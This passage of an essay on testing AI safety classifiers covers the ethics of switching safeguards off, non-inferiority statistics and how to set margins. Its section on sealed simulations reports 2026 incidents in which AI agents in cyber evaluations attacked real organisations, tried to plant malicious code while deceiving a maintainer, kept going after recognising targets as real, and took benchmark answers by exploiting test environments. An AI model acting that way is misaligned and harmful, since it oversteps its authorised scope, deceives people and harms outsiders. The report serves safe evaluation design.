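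Offline tests without safeguards can also protect the public. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They point to a concern that some developers publish only results obtained with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after someone found a jailbreak. In their checklist, they ask developers to state which safeguards were active during testing.

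### Sealed simulations

A simulation protects outsiders only if the agent in it can't reach anything real. In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed tests in which agents had done so.

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported an incident in one of its own evaluations (*Incident Report*, 2026). AISI ran seven models on two simulated computer networks, for a total of 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' classifiers against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access to find out what a capable attacker could do with the models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code.

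AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. It also wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the agent could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope.

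The incident doesn't show that the classifiers would have prevented these actions, because AISI reports no matching runs with them switched on. Developers build such classifiers mainly to stop people from misusing a model, and here nobody had asked for an attack on outsiders. AISI's decision to switch the classifiers off was separate from its decision to leave internet access on. Measuring what a classifier contributes requires runs with it switched off, but it seldom requires an unrestricted connection to real people's systems. Removing the connection entirely does make a test less realistic.

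AISI had accepted that trade-off for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider it quickly enough as models became more capable. A developer who reuses last year's test environment for a new model could easily make the same mistake.

Other agents reached outsiders even though the testers had meant to keep them offline. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. An outside firm had provided the test environment, and a configuration error had left it open to the internet. OpenAI disclosed the same kind of failure in that firm's tests of its models.

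Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a programme of 100,000 runs would have about two incidents on average. But the risk is not spread evenly across runs. One configuration error can expose every run in an environment, while a properly closed environment may have no incidents.

The models' own behaviour was an unreliable second safeguard. According to Help Net Security, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its targets as real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 concluded that it was on the live internet, then reversed that conclusion and carried on. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped on its own, but it had already gone further than Anthropic would have wanted.

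The Indian Express reports that in July, OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in their test environment and took benchmark answers from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had given the models broader capabilities than usual because the exercise was meant to measure their cyber skills.

There are good reasons to continue such tests. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told The Indian Express that AISI exists to find new behaviour of this kind, and pointed out that the public can't use the versions AISI tested. If nobody tests a model without its safeguards, an attacker may be the first to see what it does without them. But that doesn't justify leaving an agent free to act on outsiders who know nothing about the experiment.

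AISI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), it reports that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It has since tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run and changed how it designs them, and it is now resuming most of its evaluation work. Its August report had concluded that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits. For a developer planning an unprotected arm, this means checking containment separately, before switching off any safeguard.

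### Volunteers and harmless tasks

A test on stored prompts can show that a model gives a correct answer about laboratory work, but researchers need human participants to find out whether a beginner could use that answer at the bench. They run human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a task. McCaslin and colleagues quote a definition that measures this improvement against "status quo tools", such as internet search.

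The largest public example in a biology laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers.

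The risks to participants were small, and all participants gave written consent, received hourly pay and completed safety training. An ethics board approved the study. The study limited the risk to other people by using harmless tasks in place of dangerous work and by allowing participants to use their assigned tools only on the study's own devices during study hours. Specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security reviewed the possible harms of publishing the results.

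A volunteer's consent doesn't cover the risk to outsiders, who could be harmed if the volunteer later misuses skills learned in the study. This risk is slight when beginners practise standard techniques. It would be harder to dismiss if a study gave experienced biologists a model without safeguards and a task closer to real weapons work.

The results show why the choice of control matters. The main outcome in Hong and colleagues' study was completing three core tasks, which 5.2% of the language-model group did, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. That difference was well within the range of chance. On cell culture, one of the individual tasks, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This suggests some benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant.

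The study compared an unguarded model with no model. It therefore estimates how much help the models gave in total, but it doesn't show how much of that help a classifier would have removed. Answering that would take a third group with a guarded model:

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Unguarded model against internet only | How much the model helps with no classifier in the way |
| Guarded model against internet only | How much help remains with the classifier running |
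| Unguarded model against guarded model | How much help the classifier removes |

If a guarded model leaves people no worse off than the internet alone, the first comparison sets an upper limit on the third, because a classifier can't remove more help than the model gives. In this study, the first comparison found no measurable effect on the main outcome, so there would have been little difference to detect with a guarded group of similar size. Hong and colleagues also had less statistical power than planned because few people finished the tasks. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core sequence, almost three times the actual rate. At the observed rates, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

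The meaning of "status quo tools" is also changing. People who search the internet now often use chatbots too, and public chatbots usually have safeguards. A study that blocks all chatbots still measures what language models add. But a developer who wants to know what would happen if its classifiers failed should use the guarded model as the control, because people can already use that model. The guarded model is then an active control, and the unguarded group needs the ethical justification.

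### Live users

All five premises hold when a developer switches off an effective safeguard against serious harm for some of its real users. Some of those users may be attackers, the people they might hurt haven't agreed to the risk, and offline tests can answer most of the same questions.

In the invented example, the developer would need roughly 100 harmful attempts in the unprotected arm to estimate the 80% success rate to within about 8 percentage points either way. About 80 would succeed, compared with 4 under the incumbent, so the test would allow about 76 extra successful attempts at real harm. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the developer would have to remove protection from a million requests to collect those 100. Running 100 stored prompts offline gives the same precision and harms nobody, as long as the answers stay secure.

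Even the best argument for a live test rarely justifies switching off the safeguard. That argument is that stored prompts may not resemble what real attackers send, and adding more prompts of the same kind will not fix this. But testers can estimate the unprotected outcome from real traffic while the safeguard keeps working.

A live comparison of the incumbent with a candidate is easier to defend. If the candidate's true failure rate is 10%, then 100 harmful attempts in its arm would produce about 6 more successes than the incumbent would have allowed. That is far fewer than 76, but the people at risk still haven't agreed to the risk. The developer should have good offline results before starting, and should set a failure rate at which the test stops. London also defends trials that gradually send more participants to whichever option is doing better, provided each option in use is one that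 some well-informed experts would still choose.

### Objections to the alternatives

Silvio Garattini and Vittorio Bertele', two Italian drug researchers, argued in 2007 that non-inferiority trials are themselves unethical. Patients in such a trial may get a worse drug, and the trial isn't designed to show that the new drug is better. In their view, patients take this risk for a trial that benefits the manufacturer by giving it a product to sell.

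The usual defense of non-inferiority tests is that a new drug can be worth having even if it works no better than the existing one, because it may have fewer side effects or a lower price. The same is true of safeguards. One that needs less computing could run on traffic that had no protection before. Banning non-inferiority tests would make it very hard to replace an expensive safeguard with a cheaper one that works about as well.

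The objection still has some force, and in one respect it is stronger for safeguards than for drugs. If a developer switches to a slightly weaker classifier to save money, the developer keeps the savings while strangers bear the added risk. But most of that risk comes from deploying the weaker classifier. A developer can run the comparison offline, where it exposes almost nobody. Garattini and Bertele' give a good reason to keep the permitted loss of protection small and to ask who benefits from it, but a much weaker reason not to run the test at all.

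Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that members of the public often object to an experiment that randomly assigns people to one of two policies, even when they would accept either policy for everyone. A company might therefore draw more criticism for announcing a live comparison of two good classifiers than for switching all its users to the new one.

Switching everyone to the new classifier exposes more people to its unknown faults and makes those faults harder to detect, because no comparison group remains. Freedman's point about doctors also applies here. People who use different AI products already get different safeguards, for reasons that have little to do with which works best, and forbidding the comparison would only prevent anyone from learning from the difference.

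That reply doesn't address every worry behind the public's reaction. Some people may dislike being experimented on without being asked, or may doubt that the company will act on an inconvenient result. A developer can address part of this by announcing that it runs such comparisons and publishing the results. The reply also holds only if both options are acceptable, so it doesn't justify a live arm that removes an effective safeguard against serious harm.

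## What it takes to show that a new safeguard is no worse

A developer who tests a candidate safeguard against the incumbent gets two failure rates, which will almost never be equal. A non-inferiority test provides a rule for deciding whether the difference is within the margin. Choosing the margin is a separate problem, so the invented examples use 1 percentage point.

### The hypotheses and the decision rule

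Let *p*₁ be the candidate's true failure rate, *p*₀ the incumbent's, and *M* the margin. The difference *d* = *p*₁ − *p*₀ is positive if the candidate lets more attacks through. A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, which stands unless the data contradict it, and an *alternative hypothesis*, which the tester hopes to establish. In a non-inferiority test they are:

- H₀: *d* ≥ *M* (the candidate is worse by the margin or more)
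- H₁: *d* < *M* (the candidate is better, equal, or worse by less than the margin)

In a superiority test, the null hypothesis is usually that the two options are the same. Schumi and Wittes remark that a non-inferiority test seems backwards, because its null hypothesis is that the new option is unacceptably worse. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to replace the existing safeguard, which stays in place if there is too little data to reject the null hypothesis.

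The developer calculates a confidence interval for *d*. The upper end of the interval is the largest loss of protection that is plausible given the data, and if it is below *M*, the candidate counts as non-inferior. With a 95% interval, a candidate that is worse by the margin or more will pass at most about 2.5% of the time, because it can pass only if the whole interval falls below the true value of *d*. Some researchers use a 90% interval, which raises the limit to 5%.

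### Five possible results

The table applies the rule to five invented tests in which the incumbent lets 4% of attempts through. The intervals treat the attempts on each safeguard as separate samples.

| Attempts on each safeguard | Successes against incumbent | Successes against candidate | 95% interval for *d*, in points | What the developer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 320 | −1.3 to −0.3 | The candidate is better, and therefore also non-inferior |
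| 10,000 | 400 | 410 | −0.4 to +0.6 | The candidate is non-inferior; it may be slightly better or slightly worse |
| 1,000 | 40 | 41 | −1.6 to +1.8 | Nothing about which is better, or whether the loss is acceptable |
| 30,000 | 1,200 | 1,350 | +0.2 to +0.8 | The candidate is worse, but by less than the margin |
| 10,000 | 400 | 500 | +0.4 to +1.6 | The candidate is worse, perhaps by more than the margin |

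The candidate had the same failure rate, 4.1%, in the tests with 410 and 41 successes, but only the larger test justifies a switch. After the smaller one, the developer should keep the incumbent or collect more data.

In the test with 30,000 attempts, the candidate is both non-inferior and worse. This is possible because "non-inferior" only means "not worse by the margin or more". If the developer really was willing to lose up to 1 point of protection for a classifier that costs a tenth as much, the result is good enough to justify the switch. But if the developer announces that the candidate is "non-inferior", it should also say that switching would let through roughly 2,000 to 8,000 more of every million harmful attempts.

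After showing non-inferiority, a developer may also test for superiority using the same interval, without a stricter threshold. If the candidate is truly worse by at least the margin, both claims are false. But any interval that wrongly shows superiority lies wholly below zero, and therefore below the margin, so it also wrongly shows non-inferiority. The superiority test therefore cannot add to the chance of a false claim. If the candidate is equal to the incumbent, or worse by less than the margin, only the claim of superiority can be false. In both cases the chance of making any false claim is at most 2.5%. Statisticians call this kind of arrangement *closed testing*.

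Sources disagree about whether researchers can turn a failed superiority trial into a non-inferiority study. Kummervold, Johnsen and colleagues (2012), in *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, write that they should never do so. Schumi and Wittes allow it if the researchers chose the margin beforehand. Schumi and Wittes's position is more convincing, since the confidence interval is the same whatever the researchers hoped to find. Choosing a margin after seeing where the interval ends would spoil the result. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is meant to replace the agency's older paper on switching between the two kinds of test. It was still a draft when its consultation closed in May 2026.

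### Failing to detect harm

A test can fail to detect harm without ruling it out. In the invented test with 1,000 attempts, the candidate isn't significantly worse, but its failure rate could be 1.8 percentage points higher. It would therefore be a mistake to count "no significant difference" as a pass.

The mistake is common even in studies presented as tests of non-inferiority. Kummervold and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies of remote medical care. In seven, the researchers had tested for a difference, found none that was statistically significant, and claimed non-inferiority on that basis. In four of those seven, they had never set a margin.

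AI developers use similar wording in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking on difficult prompts in nine categories of forbidden content. It describes the two models as on par and adds, "For most categories, regressions are not statistically significant." The newer model scored lower in six of the nine categories. The share of unacceptable answers roughly tripled on self-harm, from 1.3% to 4.1%, and rose from zero to 7.5% on extremism.

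The table of scores gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell how large a loss would be consistent with the data. If the self-harm category had 200 prompts, for example, the 95% interval for the increase would run from just below zero to about 6 points. A serious increase would then be possible even though the result was not statistically significant.

OpenAI built the set from cases that its earlier models handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use, and the scores leave out the other safeguards around the model. OpenAI also investigated one of the drops, in the hate category, and traced it to translation requests that don't break its rules. These are reasons to interpret the scores cautiously, but they don't make a non-significant difference evidence that the models are equally safe.

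The same wording appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), where the regressions on graphic violence and violent wrongdoing "have low statistical significance". The card also reports regressions on sexual content and self-harm, without that qualification. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI describes its tests on representative prompts as primarily "a check for potentially concerning regressions". Tests of this kind are well suited to that purpose, because a detected regression is a reason to stop a release. But finding no regression is weak evidence of safety unless the developer knows how small a regression the test would have detected.

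*The Copy Ceiling* (2026) reports a similar result more carefully. The paper tests software that adds reference material to the questions put to a language model. The worst case was material added by mistake to questions outside the software's field. In 40 pairs of answers, scored from 0 to 5, the 95% interval for the change in score ran from −0.63 to +0.05. The interval includes zero, so the test detected no harm, but it also extends well past the paper's margin of 0.25. The paper's heading for the result is "no regression detected, equivalence not established".

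### Three rules for releasing an update

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate what happens when a developer bases releases on one question or the other. They study updates to AI models in general, but their reasoning applies equally to a safeguard. They compare three rules:

- *Point estimate*: release the update if the measured loss is within the margin.
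- *No detected harm*: release it unless the whole confidence interval lies beyond the margin.
- *Non-inferiority*: release it only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

Zhang and colleagues give an example that uses scores where higher is better. Expressed in failure rates, their example has an update that raises the failure rate by 20 points when the margin is 5 points. The test is small, and its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference) is 10 points. Each end of the interval is 1.645 standard errors, or about 16.4 points, from the measured difference.

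| Rule | Measured change that passes | Chance that the harmful update passes |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | An increase of 5 points or less | 6.7% |
| No detected harm | An increase of 21.4 points or less | 55.8% |
| Non-inferiority | A decrease of 11.4 points or more | 0.083% |

The paper gives the probabilities for the no-detected-harm rule (0.558) and the non-inferiority rule (0.00083). The figure for the point-estimate rule follows from the same assumptions. Under the no-detected-harm rule, an update that causes four times the permitted harm is more likely than not to be released.

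A smaller test would make this worse. With a quarter of the data, the standard error doubles and the harmful update passes the no-detected-harm rule about 81% of the time. With four times the data, it passes about 9% of the time. The non-inferiority rule removes this incentive to test less, because a small test makes it hard for any update to pass. With a quarter of the data, even an update exactly as good as the incumbent would pass only about 13% of the time.

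A Bayesian calculation, which gives the probability that the update is worse, doesn't remove the problem. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes release checks for language models that answer questions from a collection of documents. Its software estimates the probability that quality has fallen by a relevant amount, set at 3 points, and blocks the release if that probability reaches 80%. Under the stricter of two settings, a human reviews the release if the probability reaches 40%. In simulations with 200 test items in which quality had really fallen, the probability averaged 64%, too low to block the release. The human review helps, but an update with a 39% probability of being worse by the relevant amount could still go out without one. To rule out harm, the developer would have to release automatically only when the probability was low, perhaps under 5%.

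### Testing every slice

An average can hide a loss in one area. A new classifier might stop more attacks overall but miss more questions about chemical weapons, or more questions asked in Turkish. Zhang and colleagues call each such part of the test a *slice* and require the update to stay within a margin on every slice.

They simulated this with 1, 8 and 32 slices and 512 observations per slice. The update lowered the average score on one slice by 0.022, more than the permitted 0.020, and raised it on all the others. The table shows how often this harmful update passed in 20,000 simulated trials of each setting. The target was 5% or less.

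| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The 99.7% is less alarming than it looks because the update was only slightly beyond the margin, so releasing it would have done little more damage than the developer had agreed to accept. The example with the 20-point increase is better evidence that the no-detected-harm rule can let serious harm through. The simulation is more useful for showing what happens as the number of slices grows.

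Testing many slices for harm produces false alarms about good updates, so the no-detected-harm rule in the simulation used the standard remedy, a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. With 32 slices, a slice raised an alarm only if its result would occur by chance at most about 0.16% of the time. The correction also makes a real loss harder to detect, so a developer who added slices to be more careful would end up with a weaker check.

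The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction when the update has to pass on every slice. Suppose the update is harmful on the chemical weapons slice. It can be released only if it passes the test on that slice, which happens at most 5% of the time. The results on the other 31 slices can only block the release, so they can't raise that 5% limit. This holds even if the slices' results are correlated. Statisticians call this kind of rule an *intersection-union test*.

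More slices make it harder for a good update to pass, because it has to pass on all of them. Zhang and colleagues also simulated an update that was slightly better than the incumbent on every slice. With 512 observations per slice, it passed 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with 8 and 24% with 32. With 2,048, it passed in practically every trial, even with 32 slices. A developer can therefore check many slices without weakening protection, but needs enough test prompts in each for good updates to pass.

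### Searching among candidates

Testing many candidates raises the risk of a bad release, because each one is another chance for a harmful candidate to pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search among 100 candidates that were all slightly beyond the margin, and each had to pass an ordinary 5% test. Any single candidate passed less than 4% of the time, but if the developer released any candidate that passed, a harmful one went out in 97.5% of trials.

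They describe three ways to avoid this:

- Divide the error rate by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each has to pass at a level of 0.05%. In the simulation, a harmful candidate then went out in 3.0% of trials.
- Fix the order of the candidates in advance, test each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. The first harmful candidate in the list has to pass before any harmful one can go out.
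- Choose one candidate using separate development data, then test only that one on fresh data.

Choosing the candidate safeguard on development data is often the most practical approach, because the developer can try as many versions as it likes before the final test. Developers can easily test several candidates without realizing it when they set a classifier's threshold. A team that tries 20 thresholds on the final test set and picks one that passes has tested 20 candidates, even though it built only one classifier.

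A team that adjusts a failed candidate and retests it on the same prompts has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues would end the attempt at the first failure and require either new data or a plan made in advance for repeated testing. The developer can split the error rate across several attempts. For example, ten attempts at 0.5% each keep the total chance of releasing a harmful candidate at or below 5%.

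### Keeping the incumbent

When no candidate passes, Zhang and colleagues return to the incumbent safeguard, unchanged. It needs no test because its difference from itself is zero, which is within any margin. This gives the developer a default that is safe in the relative sense the test uses, since the public is no worse protected than before.

The existing safeguard may still be inadequate. If attackers have found a universal jailbreak for it, keeping it while collecting more data on a promising replacement leaves the system open to attack. The test compares the two safeguards, and a developer facing an emergency might reasonably decide that waiting is the greater risk.

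Sometimes a blend of the old and new models is a useful alternative to a full update. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which a full update would raise the average score by 0.115 but lower the score on one of eight slices by 0.06, more than the 0.01 margin allowed. They searched for blends and tested the most promising. With 2,048 observations per slice, the best search method kept 42% of the available gain on average, and no harmful blend was released in 4,000 trials. Because they designed the example so that blending would help, it doesn't show how often blending works in real models.

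Their tests with real data were less encouraging. They trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, updated them, and treated each of the ten digits as a slice with a margin of 3 points. In the first experiment, further training on only half the digits badly damaged the networks, so they tested blends of the old and updated versions. In the second, they continued training on all ten digits, which raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, and again tested blends. They ran each experiment five times, and all ten runs ended with the incumbent.

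The reason was a lack of data. Each digit had only 35 to 37 test images, and the statistical method assumes very little about the results, so its lower limit was about 41 points below the measured difference. To pass, a candidate would have had to beat the incumbent by about 38 points on every digit, which is impossible where the incumbent is already more than 90% accurate. Getting the uncertainty below 3 points would have taken about 6,658 images per digit. A method designed for paired results might need far fewer, but they had committed to this one in advance and didn't change it after seeing the failures.

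These runs show that the fallback works as intended, but not that a developer could use the procedure to approve a useful update to a large language model. Zhang and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

The guarantee has two other limits, even with plenty of data. It covers only the slices and kinds of prompts in the test, so it doesn't cover an attack nobody thought to include. And because the 5% limit applies to the harmful candidates that enter the test, harmful candidates can still make up a much larger share of those that pass if few good ones are tested. Suppose engineers test 100 candidates in separate projects over the years, and 95 are harmful. If 5% of the harmful ones and 80% of the good ones pass, the developer will release about five harmful safeguards and four good ones.

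### Claims with more than one part

A replacement also needs some advantage over the incumbent, so the full claim might be "no worse on failures and better on false refusals".

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a product change. It distinguishes success metrics, which the change is supposed to improve, from guardrail metrics, which it must not worsen by more than a margin. Under the basic rule, Spotify releases a change only if it is superior on at least one success metric and non-inferior on every guardrail metric. For a replacement classifier, the false-refusal rate would be a success metric, and the failure rate on each kind of attack would be a guardrail metric.

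Both parts of the claim have to be true of the same version at the same threshold. Otherwise the developer could show non-inferiority with a strict threshold and fewer refusals with a lenient one, even if no version did both at a single threshold. A strong result on one part also can't make up for failing the other. If the interval for the failure rate extends beyond the margin, the claim fails even if false refusals drop sharply.

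The developer needs to correct the error rate only when any one of several advantages would justify the switch. If either fewer false refusals or faster answers would be enough, the developer has two chances to find an advantage by luck, and should test each at 2.5% instead of 5%. If the developer requires both, it can test each at 5%. Computing cost seldom needs a test, because the developer can measure it almost exactly.

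Guardrails need no correction for multiple testing, however many there are. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of an experiment with two success metrics and ten guardrails. Dividing 5% by two sets the threshold for each success metric at 2.5%. Dividing by all twelve metrics would lower that threshold to about 0.4% and make real improvements much harder to confirm. This is unnecessary because dividing by two already keeps the chance of a false release at or below 5%.

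One of Schultzberg's arguments for this doesn't carry over to safety, however. He writes that if a guardrail passes by mistake but the change truly improves a success metric, then shipping the change is correct. That may be reasonable for a small loss of podcast listening, but a safety guardrail is meant to stop a classifier that really does reduce false refusals but lets through 10% of attacks instead of 4%. The conclusion is still right because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, that classifier has to pass the test on its failure rate, which it will do at most 5% of the time.

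Adding guardrails reduces the overall power of a test. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that if each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of confirming that a harmless change is harmless, all ten will do so less than 11% of the time. To have an 80% chance of approving a good change with ten guardrails and one success metric, their method requires about 98% power on each test. A developer has to allow for this when deciding how many prompts to use.

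*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) applies a joint rule to a small language model trained partly on tasks it proposes itself. A new version must be significantly better than the current one in a paired test, and its accuracy must not fall by more than 5 points on the test set of any earlier release. A check that nobody ran counts as a failure, which is a sensible rule for safeguards too. The improvement check allows for chance, but the limit on losses appears to use measured accuracy without allowing for chance. If so, it is a point-estimate rule, and in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, that kind of rule accepted a slightly harmful update about 41% of the time.

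Spotify's complete rule also blocks a change if any metric is significantly worse, even when the loss is within the margin. Here a test for harm doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it can only block a release, never approve one. It would block the invented candidate whose failure rate was 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than the incumbent's. But a large enough test will detect any real loss, however small, so the margin gradually stops mattering as the test grows. A developer may want that for a safeguard against chemical weapons, but for a spam filter it could mean rejecting a much cheaper replacement over a difference nobody would notice.

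## How much loss of protection to allow

With a margin of 1 point, the candidate passed three of the five invented tests in the previous section. With a margin of 2 points, it would have passed all five, including the one in which 500 attempts got past the candidate and only 400 past the incumbent. The choice of margin can decide the result, so the developer needs reasons for it that don't depend on how the test turns out.

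### The FDA's two margins

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises drug companies to set the margin in two steps. Its guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), defines two quantities:

- *M*₁ is the whole effect, compared with a placebo, that researchers assume the existing drug has in the new trial.
- *M*₂ is the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable.

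Researchers estimate *M*₁ from earlier placebo trials. If they show that the new drug is worse than the old one by less than *M*₁, they can conclude that it works better than a placebo. That standard is too low for a serious illness, so they usually test against the smaller *M*₂.

The largest acceptable loss of effect, *M*₂, is a matter of judgement, but the FDA does not let it exceed *M*₁, the whole effect of the existing treatment. The same limit makes sense for safeguards. Suppose a weak filter lowers the success rate of attacks from 5% to 4%. *M*₁ is then 1 percentage point, and a developer who allowed a loss of 2 points could approve a replacement that did nothing.

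The FDA illustrates the method with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In placebo trials, the existing drug, streptokinase, had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 2.1 points. The FDA used this lower figure as *M*₁ and required a new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, so *M*₂ was 1.05 points, or about 10 deaths per 1,000 patients. The trial of reteplase ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

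### Fixed margins and synthesis

The reteplase calculation is an example of the *fixed-margin method*. Researchers calculate a confidence interval for the old drug's effect from the earlier trials and base the margin on the smallest effect in that interval. They then calculate a second interval from the new trial and check whether it lies within the margin. In the *synthesis method*, they combine the old and new data to estimate the new drug's effect compared with a placebo, with a single confidence interval.

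The two methods treat chance error differently. Let SE_H be the standard error of the old drug's effect in the historical trials, and SE_N the standard error of the difference between the drugs in the new trial. To show that the new drug beats a placebo, the fixed-margin method in effect uses a standard error of

SE_H + SE_N

while the synthesis method uses

√(SE_H² + SE_N²)

If the two standard errors are 3 and 4 points, the first formula gives 7 points and the second gives 5. The fixed-margin method is always stricter.

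The synthesis and fixed-margin methods can disagree, as in this invented example with a weak incumbent. In an earlier test, a filter lowered the success rate from 20% to 14%, an effect of 6 points. In the new test, the candidate does half a point worse than the filter, so its estimated effect is 5.5 points. The standard error is 1.5 points for both the filter's effect and the difference between the candidate and the filter. Under the synthesis method, the interval for the candidate's effect has a lower end of about 1.3 points, which is above zero, so the candidate does some good. Under the fixed-margin method, the candidate fails because it could be as much as 3.4 points worse than the filter, and *M*₁ is only about 3.1 points.

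The FDA considers the extra strictness useful when testing against *M*₁, in case the old drug has become less effective. For *M*₂ it accepts the synthesis method and says it may even recommend it. The European Medicines Agency disagrees in its 2025 draft. With the synthesis method, researchers can specify only what fraction of the old effect to preserve, so they can't test whether the loss is below a fixed amount they have judged acceptable, such as 2 points. A developer whose existing safeguard is very effective has good reason to follow the European advice, because preserving a fraction of a large effect can still allow far too much loss.

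### Half of a very large effect

In the running example, 80% of harmful attempts succeed without protection and 4% succeed against the incumbent, so *M*₁ is 76 points if both rates are known exactly. If the developer had measured each rate on 1,000 prompts, the lower end of the confidence interval would be about 73 points. If a candidate had to preserve half of the 76-point effect, as the FDA required for reteplase, the allowed loss would be 38 points. The candidate could then let through almost 42% of harmful attempts, more than ten times as many as the incumbent does, and still count as non-inferior.

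Researchers often measure effects as ratios instead. The incumbent reduces the success rate by a factor of 20, which is equivalent to two successive reductions by a factor of about 4.5. Preserving half of the effect on the logarithmic scale means keeping one of those reductions, which gives a ceiling of about 18% on the success rate.

In general, let *p*ᵤ be the unprotected success rate, *p*₀ the incumbent's failure rate and *f* the share of the effect to preserve. The highest acceptable failure rate is

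*p*₀ + (1 − *f*)(*p*ᵤ − *p*₀) on the difference scale, and

*p*ᵤ × (*p*₀/*p*ᵤ)^*f* on the logarithmic ratio scale.

| Share of the incumbent's effect preserved | Ceiling on the difference scale | Ceiling on the logarithmic ratio scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 42% | 17.9% |
| Three quarters | 23% | 8.5% |
| Nine tenths | 11.6% | 5.4% |
| All | 4% | 4% |

In Anthropic's 2025 test, the failure rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. If a successor had been required to preserve only half of that effect, it could have passed with a failure rate of up to 19%, even with the effect measured on a logarithmic scale.

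According to the European Medicines Agency's draft, a large effect over placebo doesn't make a large loss acceptable. Requiring reteplase to keep half of streptokinase's effect was meaningful because that effect was small, and a somewhat weaker drug might have had no effect at all. But almost any serious safeguard would keep half of a 76-point effect.

Preserving nine tenths of the protection on the logarithmic scale gives a ceiling of 5.4%, which looks more sensible. But a developer would have no independent reason to choose nine tenths. They would choose it because 5.4% seemed about right, so they could have started from 5.4%.

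The ceiling also depends on the unprotected rate, even when the incumbent's failure rate stays the same. If only 40% of attempts succeeded without protection, preserving half on the logarithmic scale would give a ceiling of 12.6% instead of 17.9%. Users and outsiders would currently be just as well protected in either case, so it is hard to see why the acceptable loss should change.

### Judging the loss directly

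A simpler method is to set the margin at the largest loss that would be acceptable. From here on, the running example uses a margin of 2 points, which puts the ceiling at 6%.

The developer can justify such a number only by working out what it means in practice. If people make 5,000 harmful attempts a year, then 200 succeed now and up to 300 could succeed after the switch. For attempts to write scam messages, 100 more successes a year might be tolerable in return for a classifier that costs a tenth as much, especially if the savings pay for protection elsewhere. For attempts to get help with chemical weapons, the developer might allow a loss of only a small fraction of a percentage point, or none at all.

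Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that drug companies complained that the FDA's 2010 draft defined *M*₂ vaguely and subjectively, and that the final version offered no new definition. The definition is subjective, but using a standard fraction wouldn't remove the judgement, because someone has to choose the fraction. The consequences of a fraction are also harder to see than those of a margin in points.

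The European draft recommends looking at which differences earlier trials treated as important or unimportant, and consulting experts and patients' representatives. It also warns against choosing a margin just because the trial is large enough to meet it. If no feasible trial could rule out an unacceptable loss, the researchers should say so. AI developers will also be tempted to choose a margin that their test can meet, since a tighter one requires many more test prompts.

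The two regulators disagree about whether a new drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA says they can, for example if researchers show that the drug is safer. The European draft rejects this at the planning stage, when the advantages may be only assumed, and calls for weighing them after the trial has demonstrated them. For a safeguard, the answer depends on whether the developer knows the advantage before the test. It knows the saving in computing costs, so it can take that into account when it sets the margin. But it shouldn't widen the margin for a drop in false refusals that the test hasn't yet confirmed.

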